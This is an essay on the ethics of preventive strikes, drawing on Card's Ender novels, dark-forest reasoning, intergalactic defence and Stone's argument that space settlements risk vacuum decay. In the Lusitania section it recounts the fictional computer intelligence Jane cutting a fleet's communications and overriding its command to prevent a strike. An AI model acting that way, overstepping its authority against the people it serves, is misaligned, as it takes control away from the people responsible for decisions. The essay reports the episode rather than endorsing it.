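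Bolinger explains this by arguing that people who live together have to share the risk of mistakes fairly, which they can do through a social norm that treats certain behaviour as a sign of aggression. Someone who behaves that way when they could easily have avoided it has no grounds for complaint if a defender acts on it. The man who wanted to shake hands could have done nothing to avoid being tazed, so he does have grounds for complaint, however confident the dignitary was.

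The Formics at first resemble the man in the alley, because they had killed a great many people in two invasions. But people must be able to anticipate Bolinger's norm, and the Formics shared neither a language nor a norm with humans. Once they understood what they had done, they stayed away, which was almost the only signal they could send. By the time Ender fired, they were closer to the man who wanted to shake hands. The norm also covers only force that appears necessary and proportionate, so even if it permits using a taser, it would not easily permit destroying a planet.

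Another reason to prefer the word "excuse" is that the Formics had also made a mistake, since they thought they were clearing animals off a planet. If an honest and understandable mistake were enough to justify killing, neither species would have done wrong in killing the other. It is more natural to say that both did wrong and that each may have some excuse. In Bolinger's terms, a defender who makes a blameless but wrongful mistake owes an apology and compensation. Ender behaves as if he owes both. He writes a book telling the Formics' side, and he carries the last queen from world to world until he finds a place where she can start again.

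### Kessel's objection to Ender's innocence

Card works hard to persuade readers that Ender is good, and the science fiction writer John Kessel objects to how he does it in *Creating the Innocent Killer* (2004). Ender kills two boys before he reaches the Formics. At six he beats a playground bully called Stilson, and some years later he beats Bonzo, an older cadet who has cornered him in the showers. Each time he continues the beating after he has won, so that the other boy will never attack him again. The officers don't tell Ender that the boys died, and Card doesn't tell the reader about Stilson's death for 240 pages.

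Kessel thinks Card builds these scenes to support a doctrine from the sequel, where Ender's followers hold that good and evil exist "entirely in human motive, and not at all in the act". Under this doctrine, if Ender never means to kill anyone, he has done no wrong, however many die.

Card had defended the book in 1987 against the critic Elaine Radford, who compared Ender to Hitler. Kessel also mostly rejects that comparison. Card wrote that the humans did not understand what a queen's death would do and thought they were only destroying the Formics' ability to make war. Kessel finds this unbelievable. In the Second Invasion, the human commander Mazer Rackham had destroyed a single ship and watched the whole enemy fleet go dead. The weapon also reduced the planet to dust, so it would have killed everyone there even if they had no group mind. The officers had chosen Ender because he finishes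 off his opponents, and they celebrate when he does it again. Salon (2013) quotes one officer congratulating him with the words "End them or end us."

Some readers think the books judge Ender more severely than Kessel allows. *The Importance of Being Ender*, a 2013 blog post from Empires and Mangers, contrasts what Ender meant to do with what he did: "Ender meant to end a war; he actually ended a world." People in the later novels call him the Xenocide, the killer of a species, and he accepts the name. *A Few Thoughts on Ender's Game*, from The Scholar's Stage, argues that juries regularly have to decide whether pure intentions cancel a crime, so the question is a fair one for a novel.

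Kessel had anticipated the first reply. He thinks Ender's remorse only makes him look nobler, since Ender gets credit for saving humanity and then for feeling bad about it. In a 2009 postscript, Kessel agreed that intentions matter to how much we blame people, but objected to the idea that nothing else does.

Kessel's case is stronger against the officers than against Ender. Ender did not know that he was firing on anyone, and Rackham tells him afterwards, "We aimed you. We're responsible." His ignorance is a good excuse for the shot, though Kessel rightly points out that Ender had been training to destroy the Formics and might well have fired it knowingly. The officers knew the battle was real, so they need a justification. Card's doctrine that good motives are enough would not have helped them find one, because it gives someone deciding whether to fire no reason to check the facts.

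### The virus on Lusitania

Three thousand years later, in *Speaker for the Dead* (1986) and *Xenocide* (1991), humans have settled a hundred worlds governed by Starways Congress. One of them, Lusitania, carries the descolada, a very contagious virus that is deadly to humans. The native pequeninos, a small, pig-like people, cannot live without the virus because it turns them into thinking trees, the adult stage of their lives.

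Congress sends a fleet carrying the weapon that Ender used. Accounts of the reason differ. Argetsinger (2019), in *The Ender Series by Orson Scott Card*, writes that Congress sends the fleet to destroy the planet so that the virus can never spread. According to the Ender's Game Wiki, Congress first sends it to evacuate the colony, after two scientists illegally share human knowledge with the pequeninos, and orders it to destroy the planet when the colonists rebel. The danger of the virus might justify a strike as a lesser evil, but punishing a rebellion could not justify killing pequeninos who took no part in it.

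The strike would kill:

- the human colonists, including those who had no part in the rebellion;
- every pequenino, and with them the whole species, since they live nowhere else;
- the last Formic queen, whom Ender has settled there in secret, and any young she has produced;
- the virus itself, which one of the scientists believes is intelligent.

The fleet does not know about the Formics on Lusitania, so it would finish the extermination that Ender began without knowing it was doing so. Congress could hardly be blamed for not knowing what Ender had hidden. But planners can expect that there are things they don't know about a planet they have barely explored, and that is a reason to avoid a weapon whose effects nobody can undo.

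### Whether anything milder would work

The descolada cannot cross space unless somebody carries it, so its reach depends almost entirely on ships. Congress could forbid anyone to leave Lusitania and keep the fleet in orbit to enforce the ban. In the worst case, the fleet would destroy a ship that tried to escape. Congress could also have its scientists look for a cure. Any of these measures would lower the descolada's reach in the reach test without destroying the planet.

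A cure is difficult because killing the descolada virus would also kill the pequeninos. Publishers Weekly's review of *Xenocide* describes the virus as adapting rapidly to every attack. The colonists' scientists therefore try to design a replacement that does for the pequeninos what the descolada does but harms nobody else. TV Tropes notes that this would also let the pequeninos leave the planet safely. Quarantine would then be temporary, which makes it much easier to defend. While it lasted, it would still confine people who have done nothing wrong, and the other worlds would owe them supplies, medical help and as much of a normal life as possible.

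The trouble with quarantine is that it has to work every time. If the virus gets out once, a second world has it, and ships from there can carry it further. A small yearly risk therefore adds up:

| Chance of an escape each year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The yearly risk of an escape also depends on how badly people want to leave, and the fleet gives everyone on Lusitania a reason to go. SuperSummary reports that the queen does not plan to be there when it arrives, and according to the Ender's Game Wiki she later sends new queens to other planets. One pequenino leader, Warmaker, believes that his people have a religious duty to spread the virus through the universe, and the fleet is unlikely to change his mind. If the yearly chance of an escape were 0.1 per cent while the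 inhabitants felt safe, and 5 per cent once they knew that a fleet was coming to kill them, the chance of an escape before the fleet arrived would rise from 3 per cent to 79 per cent over a thirty-year voyage.

So a government that wants a quarantine to hold should promise not to kill the people inside, keep that promise, and let them see that research is under way. A fanatic like Warmaker would then have far fewer helpers, though this would not stop him.

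The defenders of the fleet still have a serious argument, because far more people live elsewhere than on Lusitania. Suppose that 10 million people live on Lusitania, counting the pequeninos, and 100 billion live elsewhere, and that an escaped virus would kill all 100 billion. With a one in ten thousand risk of escape, the expected deaths would equal those from destroying the planet. Even if destroying it must save ten lives elsewhere for each one lost, a quarantine would have to keep the risk of escape below one in a thousand. Few quarantines could do that for a century.

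This argument assumes that an escape would kill everyone. The colonists have lived with the virus for decades because early researchers found a treatment, which other worlds could use too. If an escape would kill one person in a hundred, the limits rise to one per cent and, with the ten-to-one margin, ten per cent. A good blockade might stay within those limits. Counting lives also gives no extra weight to the loss of two species, which many people would consider a separate and very great harm.

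### What the fleet could learn on the way

A fleet that travels for decades cannot fire until it arrives, so keeping the decision open during the voyage has almost no downside. If there is an even chance that something discovered on the way will make the strike unnecessary, an order that nobody can recall has an even chance of killing 10 million people needlessly. The best reason for such an order is that an enemy might fake the recall, but codes or a second messenger would guard against that without giving up the ability to recall the fleet.

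Once the fleet is in orbit, waiting another year allows time to find a cure but risks letting the virus escape. Let c be the chance of a cure in that year and e the chance of an escape. On average, waiting saves c × K lives and loses e × E, where K is the planet's population and E is the number of people an escape would kill. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if c is greater than e × E/K. If the planet has 10 million people and an escape would kill a billion, c must be more than a hundred times e. If the blockade keeps e to one in ten thousand, the chance of a cure within the year only has to exceed one per cent. By the same calculation, it is not worth waiting if the blockade leaks or nobody is working on a cure.

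In *Xenocide*, the facts change a good deal before the fleet arrives. A pequenino called Planter has the scientists remove the virus from his body, and he stays lucid until he dies, which proves that his people's intelligence does not come from it. The researchers also learn that someone engineered the virus, so its makers may be elsewhere, beyond the reach of a strike on Lusitania. Such a strike would also have killed the people who understood the virus best. As SuperSummary recounts, they replace the virus with the harmless version, which lets the pequeninos' life cycle continue as before and ends the threat that the fleet was sent to stop.

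The same researchers also discover faster-than-light travel, which weakens the case for patience because it would make a blockade nearly useless. The cure depends on this discovery, because they can make the replacement virus only outside ordinary space, on the first such flight. But if Warmaker's followers had got hold of such a ship while the original virus was still alive, they might have spread the disease to a hundred worlds before anyone could stop them, and a strike at the start would have looked wise. Waiting makes sense only if knowledge about the threat grows faster than its reach. The replacement may also have done harm that no one foresaw. The queen reveals that the original virus had begun to adapt to live alongside its hosts, so the scientists may have destroyed something that was becoming harmless, and possibly an intelligent being.

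The recall nearly fails. Jane, a computer intelligence trying to protect Lusitania, cuts the fleet's communications for a time, which blocks an order to fire but would also block an order to stop. In *Children of the Mind* (1996), Congress changes its mind and tells the fleet not to use the weapon. The admiral fires anyway, believing that Ender would have done the same, and only Jane's intervention saves the planet. Congress would have done better to send a weapon that could not fire without a fresh code from home. The fleet then could not have fired while it was out of contact, and an admiral who disagreed with the recall could not have overruled it.

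## Humanity as the expanding threat

Congress sent its fleet to Lusitania because something there might spread to a hundred worlds. Aliens watching Earth might see humanity as the same kind of threat. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes such a case.

Many of their harmful scenarios involve selfish aliens who want to eat us, enslave us or take our resources. In this one, the aliens value every civilisation for its own sake, including ours, and would prefer us to survive. But they have seen how fast we expand on Earth and how many species we have destroyed in the process, and they fear we would do the same to other civilisations. If they doubt we can change, they may destroy us to protect the others.

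Baum and colleagues think such a strike would be particularly likely early in our expansion, because a civilisation may become harder to destroy as it spreads. They add that we may only now be becoming noticeable, as greenhouse gases change Earth's atmosphere and therefore the light a distant astronomer would receive from it. They suggest leaving the recent rise in carbon dioxide out of any message we send to aliens, or at least not denying it, in case they already know.

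Baum and colleagues call an extraterrestrial attack on humanity a pre-emptive strike, but it would be preventive, since nobody on Earth can yet reach another star, let alone attack anyone there. The case for striking early is the one Begin made for bombing the Osirak reactor, that the chance to act will disappear long before the danger arrives. Baum and colleagues do not estimate how likely this scenario is, and say only that it should make us hesitate to expand.

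### Accepting our own rule

If a principle permits us to destroy an expanding species, it also permits aliens to destroy us when they have the same evidence about us as we have about that species. If we would reject their strike, we have to give up the principle or point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

A rule that permits striking any species able to destroy others is too broad. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would hit with about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Every species that can travel between stars therefore has a weapon of mass destruction. The rule would permit an attack on humanity as soon as we launched a fast probe. It would also permit an attack on whoever enforced it, since enforcing it requires the ability to destroy other species.

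A rule based on growth does little better. Humans have multiplied quickly, spread over a whole planet and driven other species to extinction. We would probably reply that this shows carelessness rather than a plan to attack a civilisation, that most people had no say in it, and that societies can change. These are good replies, but the inhabitants of almost any expanding world could make them too.

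Someone might prefer to count lives, as the reach test does. Suppose the aliens want to protect a thousand worlds with ten billion people each, and think there is a one per cent chance that humans would turn out to be destroyers. They estimate a one in ten chance that we would reach those worlds if we are, and a 0.9 chance that their weapon would work. The strike then saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 trillion, or 9 billion lives on average, and kills 8 billion. By this count they should fire, even though they think there is a ninety-nine per cent chance that we are not destroyers. Requiring ten lives saved for each life lost would protect us here, but not if there were ten thousand worlds to protect.

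This result is odd because each of those thousand worlds presumably had an early period of rapid growth too. If somebody had enforced the rule then, most of the people it is supposed to protect would never have existed. A defender could answer that those species developed more gently than we did, but astronomers many light-years away would struggle to tell the difference.

The principles that survive are more demanding. If a human fleet were on its way to wipe out an inhabited planet, we could hardly object to the inhabitants destroying the fleet, because its crews would be liable to attack. We might also have to accept a strike that killed innocent people on Earth if there were strong evidence of a coming attack, a vast number of lives at stake, and no milder way to stop us. Dipert's five conditions for preventive war require strong, objective evidence that an attack will eventually come,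 and a change in a planet's colour falls far short of that.

This test rules out only those principles that people accept when they benefit but reject when they don't. A person passes it if they really would let aliens destroy Earth on a one per cent suspicion that humanity is a threat.

Many people find it reasonable that each species may put its own survival first, since a man trapped at the bottom of a well may perhaps kill an innocent person whose fall would crush him. But this view means that two frightened species may each be permitted to destroy the other, when both would have been better off if neither had attacked.

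### How fear feeds on itself

Thomas Schelling analysed this situation in work published in 1960. A householder comes downstairs with a gun at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

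It is harder to defuse a conflict by talking when the two sides live around different stars. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) starts from the philosophical view that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting. You can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers, but not by exchanging radio signals with someone you'll never meet. Two civilisations might manage to exchange mathematics, but that would not tell either of them what the other intended.

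Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think that, without real communication, fear could push both sides towards the "risk dominant" strategy, roughly the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Here that may be to attack, and both sides may be destroyed as a result. They conclude that even publishing the location of an alien civilisation would be very dangerous.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which the universe is a forest full of hidden hunters who shoot anyone they notice. The encyclopedia entry *Dark forest hypothesis* traces its premises to what a character calls "cosmic sociology". They are:

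1. There are a vast number of civilisations.
2. Survival is the first need of each of them.
3. Civilisations keep growing, while the amount of matter stays the same.
4. No civilisation can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
5. A weaker civilisation may overtake a stronger one very quickly, through what he calls a technological explosion.

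Mind Matters (2021) explains that, given the fourth and fifth premises, even a benevolent civilisation might attack before finding out whether the other is hostile. The Formics and the humans in Card's novel went wrong in much this way. But the argument also needs a sixth premise, that attacking takes few resources, works reliably and is safe for the attacker.

The first premise is uncertain too. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds a substantial probability that we are alone, once we properly account for how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence. The silence is therefore weak evidence that other civilisations are hiding. Hiding would also have to be almost universal to explain the silence, because one civilisation in a hundred that didn't hide would be enough to break it.

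### When fear is a reason to strike

A small model shows how much depends on the sixth premise. Count the loss of your own world as 1. If you wait, the other civilisation destroys you with probability q, so your expected loss is q. If you strike, there is a probability f that the strike fails or provokes somebody, and you are ruined anyway. You also do a wrong by killing the other civilisation, which we can call c and measure on the same scale. Your expected loss is then f + c, so fear favours striking only if

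q > f + c.

If alien lives count as much as yours and there are as many of them, c is at least 1. Since q can't be more than 1, no amount of fear justifies a first strike to save only yourself. Such a strike makes sense only if you give their lives less weight than your own, or if they have forfeited some of their protection.

Now suppose that one civilisation in ten is hostile and attacks anyone it finds. The rest want to be left alone and divide equally into three groups, with c equal to 0.04 for the least scrupulous, 0.25 for the middle group and 0.55 for the most scrupulous. Suppose also that f is 0.05 and that any attack on you is fatal.

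The least scrupulous group strikes if q, the chance that another civilisation will attack, is above 0.09. At first q is 0.1, because only the hostile civilisations are a danger, so this group strikes. The group makes up three-tenths of all civilisations, and everyone can predict its decision, so q rises to 0.4. That is above the middle group's limit of 0.30, so the middle group strikes too and q rises to 0.7. That is above the last group's limit of 0.60, so every civilisation attacks, although nine out of ten wanted peace.

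The whole process depends on the first step. If f were 0.185 instead of 0.05, the least scrupulous group's limit would be 0.225. A q of 0.1 would be below that limit, so only the hostile tenth would ever attack.

### How a first strike goes wrong

The figure of 0.185 comes from Korhonen. To avoid retaliation, an attacker has to identify all the right targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third party willing to act against it. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one condition fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.185. At 90 per cent it is 0.34. These are probabilities of being attacked in return, not of being destroyed, so they overstate f somewhat. But the assumed confidence levels are also very favourable to the attacker.

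An attacker would be acting on very old information. Korhonen estimates that even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and its weapon would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the victims may have built colonies, weapons or alliances.

An attacker would also struggle to judge how advanced its target was. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century warship approaching a modern seaside resort, whose captain sees the sails of pleasure boats and concludes that he has nothing to fear. Some civilisations might set up a primitive-looking decoy to find out who attacks it. For this reason Korhonen thinks sending messages is fairly safe, which is nearly the opposite of what Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude.

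Survivors are another danger to the attacker. Korhonen says that five thousand people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at one per cent a year. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require growth of two per cent. Either period is short compared with the age of a civilisation that wants permanent security.

Korhonen also recalls the American officers who in 1954 proposed provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it became too strong. They reasoned that if war has some chance of happening each year, it will happen eventually, so it is better to fight while the enemy is weak. But war is bound to happen eventually only if the yearly chance never falls towards zero. If it starts at one per cent and halves every thirty years, the chance that war ever happens is only a little over a third.

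Unknown third parties also complicate the case for striking first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models a civilisation that wants to survive as long as possible and has found a neighbour certain to attack it. If nobody else interferes, the civilisation survives an expected 2.63 of three periods by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing. But an unseen party might punish the strike, or might have dealt with the aggressor anyway. Once the probability that such a party acts exceeds about 0.445, some beliefs about what it would do make striking the worse choice. Over two hundred periods, that threshold falls to 0.039.

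This does not show that striking is usually a mistake, because other beliefs about the unseen party would favour it. Dam says that the results are not a recommendation for any course of action. But they are evidence against the reasoning of Liu's hunters, who consider only the target in front of them and assume that the forest is full.

Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. If we discovered one civilisation nearby, they argue, there would probably be many others we had not seen, and since we are still here, something may be keeping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack, so neither would strike first out of fear. The argument's weakness is that Jebari and Asker do not know what holds the others back. It might be fear of witnesses, or the others might not have noticed us yet.

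The strongest case for the hunters is *Colder Wars*, an essay on gwern.net, which argues that first strikes in space are nearly guaranteed because nobody could trace them. A nuclear bomb leaves fallout that identifies its maker, but an attacker could secretly enter the outer part of your solar system and push one of its comets towards your planet. You would not know whom to punish, and might punish a civilisation that the attacker had framed.

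That is a good objection to relying on retaliation, and it would lower f, but it does not help the attacker against victims who survive because they were never all in one place.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has asked whether such victims could exist. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the analysis in a 2026 video, *We can guess what intergalactic war would look like*. It considers two civilisations that each control the energy of a whole galaxy and have invented everything that known physics allows. They are in neighbouring galaxies, the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, to give the attacker the best chance. Only three kinds of weapon are worth considering.

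Lasers are the most frightening weapon. If an attacker could combine the output of enough stars, the beam would carry about 10³⁵ watts. Breaking Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so this would take roughly a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't match the figures.) The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the beam can't change direction once fired. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. It can still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but a habitat that changes course now and then could be almost anywhere by the time the beam arrives.

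Relativistic projectiles, solid objects moving at close to the speed of light, can carry sensors and steer towards such a habitat. But they are slower than light, so defenders can see them coming. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give up to about 280,000 years of warning. Defenders can deflect it instead of destroying it. If they push it sideways at one metre per second when it is a light-year away, it will miss by about 35,000 kilometres, nearly three times the width of Earth. They also have to blind its sensors or exhaust its fuel so that it can't correct its course, but that takes far less energy than launching it did.

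Invasion fleets do worst. They must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and their engines would light up the sky in front of them for thousands of years. Then they have to fight a civilisation with all its industry at hand, while their reinforcements are millions of years away.

Distance helps the defender by making the attacker's information older and by lengthening the warning of anything slower than light. A defender 200 light-years away would get at most about 22 years of warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed. The advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars.

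A defender gets these advantages only if it prepares. It should watch the surrounding space, hunt down any self-replicating machines that get through, and spread its people over billions of moving habitats that carry their own fuel. Attacking such a civilisation, Millidge writes, would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The attacker would lose more in a war than it could gain, so most civilisations would presumably leave each other alone.

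Nearly all humans live on one planet, whose orbit is predictable far into the future. We would also have very little warning of a projectile. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot a probe coming at 12 per cent of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it hit. So we are easiest to destroy now, at the stage when Baum and colleagues think worried aliens would be most tempted to attack.

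Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely because nobody has destroyed Earth in the last billion years. Our survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since we wouldn't be here to notice if somebody had. It does count against aliens who destroy any living planet they find, but the aliens in Baum's scenario would have had no reason to attack until our expansion became visible. Light showing the rise in carbon dioxide has been travelling for only a couple of centuries, so even if aliens had fired a laser the moment that light arrived, it could have reached us by now only if they were within roughly a hundred light-years.

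### Stealth, numbers and unknown physics

One objection from commenters on Wiblin's presentation was that attackers might hide their weapons, or push them with light sails or narrow beams that give off much less glare than a rocket. This objection is fair, and it is strongest at very high speeds. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship moving so fast that a year of its flight takes less than an hour on board. Its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship.

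But such a ship can steer sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in that year, so, like the laser, it begins to have trouble hitting targets that keep changing course. And if it falls 0.15 seconds behind light over one light-year, it would still arrive from Andromeda about four days behind light.

Another objection was that an attacker a billion years ahead could send more weapons than anyone could deflect. That is probably right, since Millidge's conclusion is about civilisations that are roughly equal. Such an attack might well succeed, but nobody could defend it as prevention, because a civilisation so far ahead has little to fear from its neighbours. Korhonen points out that destroying a species that could never harm you does not make you any safer.

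The same objection matters more when the powerful civilisation is the one others are worried about. Even prepared worlds are then within its reach, and they may have to act before it gets so far ahead.

The last objection was that the analysis relies on present-day physics. A probe might carry one end of a wormhole to the target and then let an army through. Another commenter compared Millidge's assumptions with those of early aircraft designers, who expected planes to be as stable as boats. New physics could help either side, since defenders with wormholes could also move their forces instantly. The possibility of new physics is a reason never to put a threat's reach at exactly zero, but it isn't evidence that the reach is high.

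### What defence changes

If Millidge is roughly right, the case for destroying a distant, expanding species is weaker than it first appeared under the reach test. The aliens gave humans a one in ten chance of reaching their thousand worlds. If those worlds cut the chance to one in a thousand by spreading out and preparing, the strike saves only 90 million lives on average and still kills 8 billion.

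A pre-emptive strike would also fail the condition of necessity. A prepared world can wait until somebody attacks and then deflect the projectiles, which harms nobody. If it has to destroy crewed ships, it kills only the people carrying out the attack. So it does not have to guess what a young species will be like in ten thousand years, when the estimate of p is least reliable.

Preparation also changes the model of fear. A civilisation that has spread out is hard to destroy, so q falls. Its own first strike becomes safer, because the victim can do less in return, so f falls too. With both close to zero, the decision depends almost entirely on c. A civilisation that doesn't mind killing may still attack, but it can no longer give fear as its reason.

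Worlds that have not prepared are harder to protect. Some of Earth's neighbours, if it has any, may be young species living on one planet like us, and aliens who value every civilisation would worry about them most. These aliens could still station defences near those worlds or warn us to stay away. That would take a lot of resources, perhaps more than a single strike on Earth, but saving resources is a poor reason to kill eight billion people.

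Another worry is that defence also protects whoever settles an empty galaxy first. Wiblin expects galaxies to remain with their first settlers more or less permanently. If humans settled worlds where other species would later have evolved, nobody could easily undo it, so the last chance to stop us would come early. But the victims would be contingent people, who would exist only if we stayed away. On the strictest reading of the asymmetry, their happy lives would give no reason to strike. Even on the total view, one would have to show that their lives would go better than those of the humans in their place.

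All of this assumes that the danger is weapons or ships that a defender can deflect or shoot down. Moving habitats and good telescopes would not help against a catastrophe that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.

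## Space settlements that could start an unstoppable catastrophe

The best-known candidate for such a catastrophe is vacuum decay, though nobody knows whether it can happen. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, like a ball resting in a dip halfway down a hill. If something concentrated enough energy in one spot, space there might drop into a more stable state. The change would spread in a bubble at the speed of light, tearing apart all the matter it met. There would be no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive no sooner than the bubble.

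Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that dangers like this undermine a common reason for settling other stars: each settlement is a backup for the rest. Nuclear war or an asteroid impact would ruin one planet and an exploding star would ruin one region, so a civilisation with enough settlements would survive them. Vacuum decay would leave no backups, and every new settlement is another place where somebody could set it off.

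### Disasters that could cross a galaxy

Stone lists ten possible disasters of this kind. One is self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local rock and send the copies on to other stars. After 37 doublings, a single probe would become more than a hundred billion, about one for each star in the galaxy on a low estimate. If somebody designed the probes to attack every planet with signs of technology, they could wipe out most civilisations and prevent new ones from arising.

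Another possible danger is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that may be more stable than ordinary matter and convert it on contact. A single droplet could turn Earth into strange matter, and the conversion would throw off more droplets.

These are Stone's guesses for five of the ten:

| Disaster | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it started |
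|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone chose 10 per cent for the most speculative physics to reflect how uncertain it is, and says a conservative figure would be more like 1 per cent. In a reply to readers, Stone explained that "probably" in the title means just over 50 per cent. Stone has since put the chance that such disasters are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, an estimate that varies from day to day.

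The figure for vacuum decay is probably too high for this purpose. Lukas Finnveden, one of the commenters, pointed out that it came from a survey question about whether decay was possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anybody could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answered that the laws permit a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. He is right that something can be physically possible without being achievable, and only achievable disasters are a reason to worry about settlements.

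### How small risks add up

Let x be the chance that one settlement starts a disaster in a given century, and let n be the number of settlements. If they act independently, the chance that none of them starts one is (1 − x)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

If each settlement has a one in a billion chance per century of starting an unstoppable catastrophe, a million settlements have about a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster per century. With a billion settlements the chance is 63 per cent, and with a hundred billion disaster is practically certain. The risk also accumulates over time, so even a million settlements would have a more than 99.99 per cent chance of disaster over a million years.

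Both accidents and deliberate acts count towards x. Stone thinks the most likely motive for a deliberate act would be to end suffering on a vast scale, and some people who believe that only suffering matters might see vacuum decay as a painless way to do it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, wrote that a hundred billion settlements would together face a hundred billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent per century, each settlement's risk would have to be below one in ten trillion. Ord added that the settlers would not need to be that confident of their own safety, as long as the real chance was that low.

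Ord also weighed the benefit of backup planets against the danger they add. Suppose each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can resettle dead planets. The chance of extinction per century is then about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. With six, the chance that all fail separately is one in a million, and the chance that one destroys everyone is about six in a million. Beyond six, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and at a million planets the extinction risk is 63 per cent per century. Ord chose these figures arbitrarily, but the risk would fall and then rise for a wide range of others.

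### Shared flaws, defences and monitors

The formula assumes that the settlements' risks are independent, which they probably would not be. Suppose all settlements inherit the same laws and machines, and there is a 1 per cent chance that these contain a flaw. The flaw would give each settlement a one in a million chance of starting a disaster in a century, and without it there would be no risk. Each settlement's average risk is then one in a hundred million. If a hundred billion settlements each had that risk independently, a disaster would be almost certain. But because either all of them have the flaw or none do, the chance of a disaster is only about 1 per cent.

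All settlements are subject to the same physics. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay, no number of settlements can raise the risk from it above 50 per cent. Stone's conclusion that catastrophe is nearly certain therefore holds only if at least one of these disasters is possible. Stone now considers shared values one of the strongest reasons to doubt the argument, because civilisations that agree about what matters are unlikely to risk destroying everything.

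Some of the disasters also look preventable. Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could find and destroy hostile probes before they became too numerous, and the advantages of defenders in space support his view. In 2025 Stone argued that attackers would eventually win, mainly because nothing can stop vacuum decay. But vacuum decay is already on the list of disasters, so using it to show that probes would win counts it twice. Stone now thinks physics probably favours defenders.

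Fleeing would not help much against vacuum decay. Travelling in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would not by itself put two ships beyond each other's reach, contrary to one commenter's suggestion, because such speeds do not simply add up. Two ships that each travel at 70 per cent of light speed move apart at about 94 per cent of it, so a bubble that started on one would eventually catch the other. Another commenter estimated that the expansion of the universe would carry the ships out of each other's reach only after about 20 billion years.

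The most promising reply, which several commenters give, is that AI systems will travel with the settlers, monitor them and stop anyone from starting a disaster. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* on another forum argues that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly control every settled world, so no resident could cause a disaster. Stone answers that the first ship might leave before such a system exists, and that its passengers' descendants might refuse to accept one. This is a good reason to have the monitors ready before the first ship leaves, but it does not show that disaster is inevitable if they are.

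### Why a strike would have to come early

Once a bubble of vacuum decay exists, nothing can stop it, not even destroying the place where it started. In the reach test, r is therefore close to one, but s, the chance that a strike stops the bubble from spreading, is zero. Any strike would have to come before the disaster started, when the people it would kill might still be building an ordinary laboratory.

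A pre-emptive strike on a distant settlement might have to come decades before the settlement could start a catastrophe. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that no government could keep order between stars, because its police would always arrive too late. One of Torres's examples is the possible planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away. If its inhabitants started building a dangerous machine, a government on Earth would find out about 20 years later, and its weapon would take at least another 20 years to arrive. By then the inhabitants might have used the machine, or dismantled it and raised a generation who had never heard of it.

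A force stationed at Gliese 581 could act much faster than a distant one, which would know too little to justify a strike. But the local force could also inspect the machine, cut off its power or arrest its builders, so it would hardly ever need to destroy the planet.

### An enforcer for the galaxy

Stone nonetheless considers an enforcer as one way to make expansion safe. Under this plan, no civilisation except the enforcer could own enough resources to cause a disaster. If vacuum decay required the energy of a hundred stars, for example, each of the others might be allowed ninety-nine. The enforcer would use its greater resources to monitor communications, draw borders and eliminate any civilisation that grew too large.

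This would be a standing policy of preventive strikes against people who may intend no harm. A settlement might exceed its limit because it needed to house more children. If its leaders had agreed to a clear limit and could easily have stayed below it, they might have little ground for complaint, since Bolinger's argument about shared norms of self-defence would apply to them. But destroying the settlement would also kill the children, who never agreed to the limit.

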